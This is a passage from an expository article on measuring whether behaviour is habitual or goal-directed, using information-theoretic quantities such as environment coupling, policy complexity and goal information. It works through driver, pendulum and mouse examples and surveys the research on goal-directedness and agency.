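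A driver with many exits can therefore outscore a person with two keys just by having more options. Dividing each score by the entropy of the action makes agents easier to compare, but a high score on one measure still limits the other. The driver who also chooses lanes scores 50% on each, and no agent can have both 70% conflict and 70% synergy on the same events.

Pandžić and colleagues partly avoid these limits because they calculate conflict from current events and complexity from all events so far. With those definitions, the limit becomes

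conflict + complexity ≤ H(Aₜ₊₁) + I(Aₜ₊₁; E₁:ₜ₋₁ | Eₜ)

The extra term is the information that earlier events add once the current ones are known. In the fourth row it is 1 bit, which allows conflict and complexity to reach 1 bit each. Memory can also reach 1 bit because past actions are no longer independent of the events, since the first turn reveals whether the first two lamps matched.

For a two-action agent, reaching the maximum on memory comes at a price. New events can influence the next action only to the extent that past actions leave it uncertain:

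I(Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | A₁:ₜ) ≤ H(Aₜ₊₁) − I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ)

If memory equals the full entropy of the action, the right-hand side is zero, and nothing new in the record affects what the agent does next. An action routine behaves this way by definition, and a planner can too when there are no surprises. But a planner who sometimes changes course because of unexpected traffic must score below the maximum, so the highest possible memory score is poor evidence of flexible planning.

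The limits also complicate the prediction that a model-based agent will have medium conflict, high memory and high complexity. If past actions are independent of the events and all three scores use the same events and scale, memory can't be high while conflict is only medium. The prediction could still hold if the labels only rank agents against each other on each measure separately, or if the agent's actions affect which events it meets. A tester would need to know which of these applies before treating the predicted pattern as a standard.

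### Limited capacity predicts the opposite

Research on limited processing capacity often predicts the opposite, that habits depend less on the state of the world. Its central measure is policy complexity, the mutual information between states and actions, I(S;A), where S now stands for the state, not synergy. Policy complexity equals environment coupling when the recorded events describe the state. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) use policy complexity to define how much mental effort a policy takes.

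Policy complexity is zero when an agent acts the same way in every state. It is highest when each state has its own action. Reducing it is called policy compression, and an agent has to compress its policy if the best one requires more information than it can process. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, give the best policy under such a limit as

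π(a | s) ∝ P(a) exp[β Q(s,a)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q(s,a) is the expected reward, and P(a) is how often the agent takes that action across all states. The parameter β rises with capacity.

Deng and Haith (2024), in *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck*, derive a formula of this kind step by step, with costs in place of rewards. In terms of rewards, the derivation is:

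1. Subtract a price for information from the expected reward, giving E[Q(S,A)] − I(S;A)/β, with mutual information in natural units.
2. Differentiate with respect to each π(a | s), keeping the probabilities in each state equal to 1 in total.
3. Set the result to zero. This gives Q(s,a) − (1/β) ln[π(a | s)/P(a)] = c(s), where c(s) is the same for every action in a state.
4. Solve for π(a | s).

The third step shows that the agent departs from its usual mix of actions, P(a), only as far as the extra reward justifies. P(a) depends on the policy, so we have to solve for both together.

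Papers differ on whether a larger β means a simpler or a more complex policy. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same information penalty to sequences of decisions and uses β as the weight on that penalty, so a larger β means a simpler policy.

### How compression produces perseveration

Perseveration means repeating a usual action when the situation calls for another. Lai and Gershman illustrate it with three states, two of which share the same best action. Suppose a driver's evenings are clear, wet or affected by roadworks, equally often. Left is best on clear and wet evenings, right is best during roadworks, and going straight on is never useful. The best exit is worth 1 and the others nothing. Solving the formula gives these results:

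| β | Correct exit overall | Left during roadworks | Coupling (bits) | Conflict (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 or less | 67% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 47% | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 21% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 0.92 | 0 |

With very little capacity, the driver always turns left, even into roadworks. This is the correct exit on two evenings in three and requires no information about the evening. As capacity grows, the driver turns right more often during roadworks, but the remaining mistakes on those evenings are all left turns, never straight on. A standard reinforcement learner without the P(a) term would divide its mistakes equally between the two wrong exits.

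Conflict is zero at both ends of the table, so it can't distinguish the driver who always turns left from the one who always chooses correctly. Coupling can distinguish them, but it is higher for the better-informed driver.

Lai and Gershman tested this account online with 200 people, who learned which of three keys earned a reward for each picture. The tasks varied how often pictures appeared and how many keys were correct, while keeping average and maximum rewards equal across the conditions within each task. People favoured the keys they pressed most often overall, and this bias grew when pictures shared a rewarded key and when memory load increased. Time pressure further reduced policy complexity and strengthened the bias. Models that didn't penalise complexity couldn't explain the results, including one that combined reinforcement learning with working memory.

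This is good evidence that people save effort by ignoring part of the state. But the experiment didn't devalue the rewards, and a person who still wants a reward may accept a few mistakes to make the task easier. This kind of perseveration isn't necessarily a habit by the definitions used here.

The formula for the driver contains both kinds of control. With β = 1.39, the driver turns left on 93% of clear evenings. If getting home quickly stops mattering, and the values change at once while the driver's usual frequencies stay the same, every exit has the same value and only P(a) affects the choice. Left turns then fall to 78% on clear evenings and rise from 47% to 78% during roadworks. The fall on clear evenings shows that the driver was partly working for the outcome, although the driver still usually turns left.

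Deng and Haith found a similar bias in movements. They asked 28 people to reach for targets in seven directions, then made the central target much more common than the others. Reaches to the other targets shifted towards the centre. The shift was larger with the non-dominant hand, which they think has less capacity available to control it.

If the cost of an error grows with its square and past movements follow a Gaussian distribution, the formula predicts an average direction of

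(βs + εs₀) / (β + ε)

where s is the target, s₀ is the repeated direction, and ε measures how tightly past movements cluster around it. With a target at 30°, a repeated direction of 0° and β nine times ε, the average reach is 27°, a bias of 3°. Deng and Haith set their model to produce a bias of about that size for slow movements, and estimated that errors in initial direction cost 6.73 times as much in fast ones, which are harder to correct on the way. This reduces the predicted bias to about 0.5°. In data from an earlier experiment with 16 people, slow reaches were biased and fast ones were not.

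People showed less bias when they reached quickly, but more when they had less time to choose a key. Hurrying a decision leaves less time to process information, whereas hurrying a movement can make the consequences of errors worse. Faster actions are therefore not necessarily more habitual.

### When low coupling means habit

In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) describes consumers with a formula of the same form. As β approaches infinity, the consumer becomes the perfect optimiser of economic textbooks, and as β approaches zero, only a default way of acting remains, which Bhandari calls pure habit. This is a definition, not an experimental finding. It is close to the value-free account, except that a value-free habit can differ from one situation to another.

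A driver who has practised a separate response to each pair of lamps has the maximum coupling for a two-action agent. Pandžić and colleagues would see this as consistent with a habit, but the driver is far from pure habit by Bhandari's definition. For a driver who turns left even during roadworks, the interpretations are reversed. The framework in *Habitizing Diffusion Planning* is closer to Pandžić and colleagues on this point, because its habits depend on the current state.

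The disagreement is partly about which behaviour to call a habit. A cue-driven response can have high coupling, and perseveration has low coupling, but both can continue after the outcome has lost its value. A tester can't distinguish perseveration from concentration on a goal by low coupling alone, so it helps to know whether the events an agent ignores affect its goal. Ignoring roadworks delays the driver, but ignoring a bakery does no harm if the driver isn't hungry.

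Compression can also increase action memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* explains that an agent able to predict its next action from its previous ones can discard information about the state. Its approach encourages action sequences that a standard compression algorithm can shorten, and a long run of alternating turns is easy to shorten. *Sensory Compression as a Unifying Principle for Action Chunking and Time Coding* reports that restricting sensory information in recurrent network models led them to track time internally and learn routines suited to predictable surroundings.

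In both cases, using less sensory information favours actions that follow from earlier actions. This probably produces high action memory with low coupling, which Pandžić and colleagues would count as evidence of intention. An agent could therefore score as more intentional by their criteria while becoming more dependent on routines.

### Skill and variable actions

Practice doesn't always make actions more uniform. Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues (2023) compared two theories of skill in *Skilled motor control of an inverted pendulum implies low entropy of states*. In one, practice turns actions into a routine and makes them less variable. In the other, perceptual control theory, skilled people vary their actions to keep the result steady, as when a driver accelerates and brakes to hold the same speed.

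The 36 participants used two keys to swing a simulated pendulum upright and balance it. After four practice trials, each person had two minutes with each of eight pendulum lengths. The shortest was the hardest. The score penalised time spent away from a nearly still, upright position. At each moment, the action was pressing the left key, the right key or neither, and the state was the pendulum's angle and speed.

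Scores rose with the entropy of actions given the state, H(A | S) (rank correlation 0.944), and fell with the entropy of the states, H(S) (−0.982). The pattern also held at each pendulum length separately, with correlations from 0.719 to 0.979 for actions and from −0.747 to −0.992 for states, so easier pendulums don't explain all of it.

Skilled players kept the pendulum in a small range of states by pressing keys often. The upright position is unstable, so they had to keep making small corrections in both directions. For this task, the result supports perceptual control theory over the idea that skill means uniform actions. If the tester treats the pendulum's state as the current events, H(A | S) also measures conflict, so the better players had more conflict.

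A player who applies a fixed rule but sometimes misjudges the pendulum's angle can have high conflict, so high conflict doesn't necessarily mean that a player was choosing between options. Catenacci Volpi and colleagues simulated controllers at 26 skill levels, lowering skill by replacing more of the controllers' actions with random ones. When the controllers' observations had no errors, the estimated action entropy fell among the best controllers. Adding observation errors brought the results much closer to the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.908 between score and action entropy.

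The estimates of action entropy may also be too low. The researchers divided the states into 200,000 combinations (1,000 ranges of angle and 200 of speed), but each trial had only 7,026 samples, and entropy tends to be underestimated when there are so few samples per state. Poor players let the pendulum swing through more states, so their action entropy was probably underestimated most, which would exaggerate the correlation with skill.

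The noise-free simulations strengthen this concern. A random controller should have an action entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three actions, and a perfect one should have almost none. Yet action entropy tended to rise with the score (correlation 0.67). The researchers checked the information between actions and later states with another estimator, but they don't report doing so for action entropy. The finding that skilled players kept the pendulum in fewer states is easier to accept, since it also appears in plots of where the pendulum went.

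In a supplementary simulation, a controller designed to use little information combined high skill with low action entropy, so human anatomy and the task don't force every good controller to vary its actions. Catenacci Volpi and colleagues take this as evidence that the variability came from how people control the pendulum and not only from the task. They leave open whether other skills would show the same pattern, and suggest that a tennis serve, which has to land in a particular place, might produce very uniform movements.

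The study doesn't establish whether the skilled players were acting out of habit. The researchers didn't calculate action memory, and they excluded the practice trials, so the results don't show how action entropy changed with learning. A player who had learned to push automatically against every tilt could vary the keys as much as one who was deliberately trying to keep the pendulum upright. Asking both players to keep the pendulum spinning instead could reveal the difference.

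## Testing whether actions depend on the goal

A habit and a plan can leave identical records and still respond differently when the goal changes. A tester who can change the goal can therefore measure how much the next action depends on it. This quantity is the goal information:

I(Aₜ₊₁; G | Sₜ) = H(Aₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) − H(Aₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, G)

where G is the agent's goal and Sₜ is the state of the world. The state is needed because the same goal can call for different actions in different places. Suppose a driver who wants the shop turns left when coming from the north and right when coming from the south, and a driver who wants to go home does the reverse. If both directions are equally common, the goal alone gives no information about the turn. Once the direction is known, the goal gives 1 bit.

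### Devaluation in bits

Outcome devaluation is a simple case, because the goal variable has only two values: the agent wants the outcome or it doesn't. Suppose the tester tosses a fair coin before each test to decide whether to devalue the outcome. The agent responds with probability p if the outcome is still valued and q if it is not. The goal information is then

I(A;G) = h((p + q)/2) − ½ [h(p) + h(q)]

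where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p.

| Responds when valued | Responds when devalued | Goal information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.531 |

For example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the agent responds in 75% of all tests, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. Knowing the outcome's value reduces the entropy to an average of 0.720 bits, so the goal information is 0.091 bits.

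The bottom two rows show why the tester should report both response probabilities along with the bits. An agent that responds 20% of the time and stops completely after devaluation scores only 0.108 bits because it rarely responded in the first place. An agent that responds mainly when it doesn't want the outcome scores as high as one that responds mainly when it does.

Detecting a weak dependence takes many tests. Suppose an agent responds in 18 of 20 tests with a valued outcome and in 12 of 20 with a devalued one. The estimate is again 0.091 bits, including an average upward bias of about 0.018 bits for 40 tests. Shuffling the values between tests gives p = 0.065, so 40 tests are too few to establish a dependence of this size.

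### Why the goal has to vary at random

If the agent chooses its own goals, something else may affect both goal and action. Suppose a driver goes to the gym on Fridays and home on other days, and a diversion that the tester hasn't recorded sends all traffic left on Fridays. The goal then predicts the turn perfectly, even if the driver would have turned left on Fridays whatever the goal. Assigning the goal by coin toss makes the diversion equally likely under either goal, so any difference in the turns beyond chance must be an effect of the assignment.

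The tester should measure this effect at the first junction where the two goals require different turns, before the driver's location reveals the goal.

Randomising the goal doesn't show how the assignment affects the action. A driver may have learned to turn left at the church whenever someone says "toilet paper", without thinking of the shop. The request is then just another cue. Devaluation experiments reduce this problem by changing the outcome's value somewhere other than where the agent acts, so the test contains no new cue. With people or software, the tester can use a different errand each time, because an agent that alternates between the same two goals for months may learn a stored response to each.

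The tester must also withhold the outcome during the test, as in the rat experiments, or a habit can start to look goal-directed. For example, the model-free agent's stored value Q falls from 1 to 0.35 over ten presses that bring nothing it wants. If the agent presses with probability 0.9 × Q and presses still deliver food, Q falls only when the food has lost its value, and the goal information rises from zero to 0.28 bits purely through new learning. If presses deliver no food, Q falls equally whether or not the food has lost its value, so the goal information stays at zero.

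### How much goal information an agent needs

A low score doesn't always mean that an agent ignores its goal. van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, studied how little goal information an agent can use and still perform well. They looked for the policy that minimises

I(G; Aₜ | Sₜ) − β E[U]

where E[U] is the expected future reward and β sets how much reward matters. Their simulated agent moved around six connected rooms to reach a randomly chosen cell. With half the goal information that the best policy required, it still earned close to 90% of the maximum reward.

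*Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (van Dijk, 2013) found that in a similar grid, identifying the goal took 9.4 bits, but acting as well as possible took only 1.06 bits per step on average. An agent with four possible moves can use at most 2 bits per step, and in many places the same move suits most goals.

Minimising goal information produced what van Dijk calls ritualised behaviour. The agent tended to travel along the same lanes, in line with the doorways, wherever it was going. An agent that chose at random between equally good moves used the rooms more evenly. The difference arises because goal information is smallest when the agent's actions for each goal resemble its average actions across all goals.

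These rituals may look like habits, but the agent still reached every goal by a shortest path. Suppose a driver has four equally likely errands and comes to a fork. The north road is on a shortest route to all four, and the east road is on an equally short route to two of them. If the driver always goes north, the choice gives no information about the errand, but if the driver goes east for those two errands, it gives 1 bit. Both drivers take a shortest route every time, but a tester who changed the errand and watched only this fork would wrongly conclude that the first driver was ignoring it.

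The tester therefore needs to know where the goals require different actions. In the six-room grid, van Dijk and colleagues found peaks where routes to different doorways crossed, because the agent could put off choosing until it reached those points. They point out that such an agent keeps its options open and reveals as little as possible to an observer.

van Dijk also measured how much goal information was new at each step, given the agent's earlier states and actions. The amount was high around doorways. Before a doorway, the agent needs to know which room contains the goal, and after it, where in the room the goal is.

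This measure can't identify an action routine by itself. Riegler and Polani (2019) study such routines, which they call "scripts", in *On information-optimal scripting of actions*. If each goal has its own script and the first action reveals which one is running, later actions contain no new information about the goal. The same is true of a planner whose first turn reveals its destination. Changing the goal after the first action would distinguish the two, since a planner can change course while a script runs to its end.

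The tester's description of the goal matters as well. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, give the example of an agent on a number line whose goal is one step to the left or right. Its distance from the goal is enough to calculate how valuable its position is, but not which way to move. If the tester records only the distance, the recorded goal gives no information about the move, although the real goal determines it. The loss is

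I(A; G | S, Z)

where Z is the description of the goal. Here it is 1 bit if both directions are equally likely. In simulated tasks with cubes, agents succeeded much less often with goal descriptions learned for predicting value than with descriptions learned for choosing actions, even though the value estimates were reliable.

### What the agent's path reveals

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) define goal revelation as I(G; ξ | s), the information that an agent's path ξ from starting state s gives an observer about the agent's goal G. They developed it to study how much power people keep when an AI system assists them, but the definition applies to any agent whose goal varies.

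Goal revelation is zero if the agent behaves the same way for every goal, as a habit that ignores goals does. A low value can also have other causes, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate by grouping together all goals that lead to the same policy. With Z now standing for the group,

H(G | ξ, s) = H(G | Z, s) + H(Z | ξ, s)

The term H(G | Z, s) is goal-policy aliasing, the uncertainty that remains because several goals lead to the same behaviour. If the bank and the bakery are next door, a driver may take the same route to both. The tester can't find out which one the driver wanted by recording that route for longer, and would have to change the situation, for instance by closing the road between the two buildings.

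The term H(Z | ξ, s) is policy-trajectory ambiguity, which arises when different policies can produce the same path. A longer record often reduces it. For the driver who has a left or right goal and follows it at nine forks in ten, a record of each exit taken leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the goal after one turn, 0.26 after two and 0.14 after three.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated both terms for 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations with five possible goals. On average, the path revealed 0.50 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the goal. Ambiguity accounted for 1.69 of the remaining bits and aliasing for 0.14. These figures reflect the noisy outcomes in the simulation, and a driver's goal on ordinary roads would probably be much easier to infer.

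Actions can also reveal a goal without achieving it. In another of their examples, a person reaches either of two goals 90% of the time, and the path reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone rewires the controls so that each goal leads to the other's outcome, the path still reveals 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. A tester who finds that actions change with the goal should also check that the new actions suit the new goal.

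### Inferring a goal from the record

If the tester can't change the goal, it is still possible to ask whether some goal would explain the behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A mouse stands between two places where there may be cheese. The cheese is on the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The calculation runs as follows:

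1. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. Here these policies have the form π(d | s) ∝ exp[β U(d,s)], where d is the direction, s is the cheese's position and U is the resulting value.
2. Choose the β that best predicts the mouse. Moving towards the cheese with probability 0.8 requires e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = ln 2.
3. Calculate the average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
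4. Subtract the value for random guessing, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is 0.19.

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats (natural units), or 1 bit, which is the maximum for two options.

A well-trained habit would also pass, since a mouse that runs towards the smell of cheese out of habit, even when it no longer wants any, scores 0.69 too. In this example the score equals environment coupling, which Pandžić and colleagues associate with habit. If the cheese were devalued, the habitual mouse would keep its score, while a mouse that became indifferent and moved at random would fall to zero. But a mouse that now fled from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure does not distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it, so the tester has to check the direction separately.

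The measure requires the tester to choose which variables count as decisions and which as possible targets. If the target is the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. The tester must also be able to run other policies in the same environment or a model of it, so a passive record is not enough. When MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a grid with a cliff, the score fell as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell as they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

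A Bayesian test by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compares two explanations directly. A "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal, with some mistakes. Starting from even odds,

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)]

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" compares two explanations of how a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device explanation treats the triangle as responding to the cell in front of it and its own last move, while the agent explanation treats it as heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Running in circles and turning at walls both strongly favoured the device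 explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon still counted as an agent, even though 36 steps would have been enough.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The test classified it as an agent if goals could change, but would have favoured a device if each agent had to keep one goal throughout. The tester must therefore specify the possible goals and how often they change, as well as the environment and the range of possible devices.

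A habit could pass this test too. Suppose the triangle has a stored move for every location, and these moves lead to the magenta balloon. The devices in the experiment don't take location as an input, so none of them can represent this habit, and the test favors the agent explanation. Adding location to their inputs would let them represent it, though a large table of moves might still be a more complicated explanation than a single goal. Orseau and colleagues accept such results. Their example is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which is entirely reactive when used without search but is still much easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its weights.

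McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, go further and show that every system has some description in terms of goals and beliefs. The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. They pair a system with an imagined environment and a success event, and the description fits if no other policy would make success more likely. It therefore always fits when the success event is a trivial one that happens whatever the system does.

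Requiring the goal to single out one policy doesn't exclude habits either. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is the single best one for some environment and goal exactly when it is deterministic. A driver with a fixed response at each of ten junctions meets this condition, since the goal could be to make exactly those ten turns. The theorem assumes that the tester knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. That is far more than any record contains, and it still doesn't rule out a goal.

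In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. They also show that random behaviour can have a goal when memory is limited. For example, a driver might need the second of two identical exits but be unable to remember whether they have passed the first. The driver will fail by always taking an exit or by never taking one. Taking each exit with probability one half succeeds a quarter of the time, the best possible without memory.

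*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes more broadly that whether a system such as a thermostat has agency depends on the observer's reference frame. This is a good reason for testers to state their assumptions. Some tests are still more informative than others, because once a tester has fixed the outcome and the available actions, an experiment can show whether devaluing the outcome changes behaviour.

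### The lookup table

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah in which one program plays noughts and crosses by searching through the possible continuations of the game, and another looks up each move in a giant table. Both programs make the same move in every position, so no record of their games can distinguish them, but only the one that searches seems to be driven by a goal.

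Changing the goal can distinguish a search program from a fixed table of moves. If three in a row now loses, a search program given the new rule can change its play immediately, while a table prepared for the old rule still gives the same moves. But a program that can switch to a second table, prepared for the new rule, would also change its play. A large enough table would pass any finite set of tests, so a behavioural test can't prove that an agent searches.

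The test can make the table implausible, however. If the tester can switch 20 rules on or off independently, the program needs over a million tables. If the program learned its moves from experience, it can't have learned moves for rules it has never encountered, unless what it learned generalises. The tester needs to know the agent's history to judge whether a goal is new. Someone may also have filled in the table by running the search program, in which case the planning took place earlier, outside the agent under test.

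A mathematical result makes this reply more precise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) starts from an earlier theorem about agents that succeed at many complex goals. The theorem shows that a tester can reconstruct how the environment works just by giving such an agent goals and watching its choices.

For example, suppose a tester wants to infer from a driver's choices how often a bridge is open. The tester sets a goal that the driver can meet in two ways: turn left now and find the bridge open on at most k of the next n visits, or turn right now and find it open on more than k. A capable driver picks whichever is more likely to succeed. As the tester raises k, the driver's first turn switches from right to left near the expected number of openings in n visits.

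For a deterministic agent, the theorem limits the error in the estimated probability P to

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here n is the depth of the goals, meaning the number of subgoals in sequence. The agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If the bridge is open 70% of the time and the agent is as successful as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.20 for goals of depth 11 and 0.06 for depth 101. At a depth of 1 the formula gives no limit, so success at very short goals doesn't imply that the agent has a model of the world.

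Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. A strengthened version requires success at fewer goals, though their number still grows exponentially with depth. A rat or a commuter couldn't be tested on all of these goals, but software that accepts instructions could be tested on some of them.

The theorem rules out an agent that responds to each situation the same way whatever its goal. An agent could still pass by using a table that lists the right action for every goal, because the table's entries would together contain the information about the bridge. So success across many goals shows that the agent contains enough information to predict its environment, but not that it uses that information to search for a plan.

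Establishing the mechanism behind a system's actions requires examining its internal states. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether these states change as beliefs about hidden parts of the world should, and whether the system's actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This test is stricter than one based on behaviour, but the tester still has to propose the particular problem that the system is interpreted as solving.

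### A combined procedure

Passive measures are cheaper than interventions and can narrow down the explanations worth testing. A tester can combine them in this order:

1. Calculate action memory, environment coupling and synergy, then recalculate memory with the relevant state held fixed. List the explanations that fit the results.
2. Find an intervention for which those explanations predict different actions, and write down the predictions.
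3. Check that the agent knows which action brings about which outcome, and that it has registered any change in the outcome's value.
4. Assign goals at random, using unfamiliar ones where possible, and withhold the outcome until the test is over.
5. Calculate the goal information where the goals first call for different actions. Shuffle the goals between tests to see what chance would produce, and check that the actions suit the goals.
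6. If the goal makes no difference, change the cue or the previous action before calling the behaviour a habit.

The right intervention depends on which explanations remain:

| Passive result | Explanations to separate | Intervention | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events predict the action, singly or together | A stored response, or a plan that uses the events | Devalue the outcome and keep the events the same | The planner's response changes; the stored response continues |
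| Past actions predict the next, while events add little | An action routine, or a plan for the whole trip | Change the goal partway through | The planner changes course; the routine runs to its end |
| Past actions predict the next, and someone else may be giving instructions | A goal inside the agent, or an outside instruction | Change or remove the instruction | Only the agent that follows instructions changes |
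| The agent nearly always does the same thing | Perseveration, or a constant goal that the action serves | Make another action better for the same goal | The planner switches; perseveration continues |
| Nothing in the record predicts the action | Random choice, or a goal missing from the record | Assign the goal at random | Only the agent with a goal changes its actions |

Suppose a driver's turns on the way home depend strongly on earlier turns and hardly at all on traffic. The driver is alone, so the main candidate explanations are an action routine and a plan for the whole trip. On 40 evenings, the tester phones the driver after the third junction. On 20 of those evenings, chosen at random, the tester tells the driver to collect a parcel from an address that is new each time and requires leaving the usual route at the next junction. On the other 20, the tester calls about something unrelated.

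The driver makes the usual turn at the next junction every time. Two junctions later, the driver leaves the usual route on 18 of the 20 parcel evenings and on none of the others. The estimated goal information is therefore zero at the first of these junctions and 0.76 bits at the later one. The driver may have been running a short routine that had to finish before the new goal could take effect, or may have needed time to work out the new route. Phoning the driver during a long wait at a red light would help separate these explanations. If the delay disappears, the driver probably needed time to think, and if it remains, a routine is more likely.
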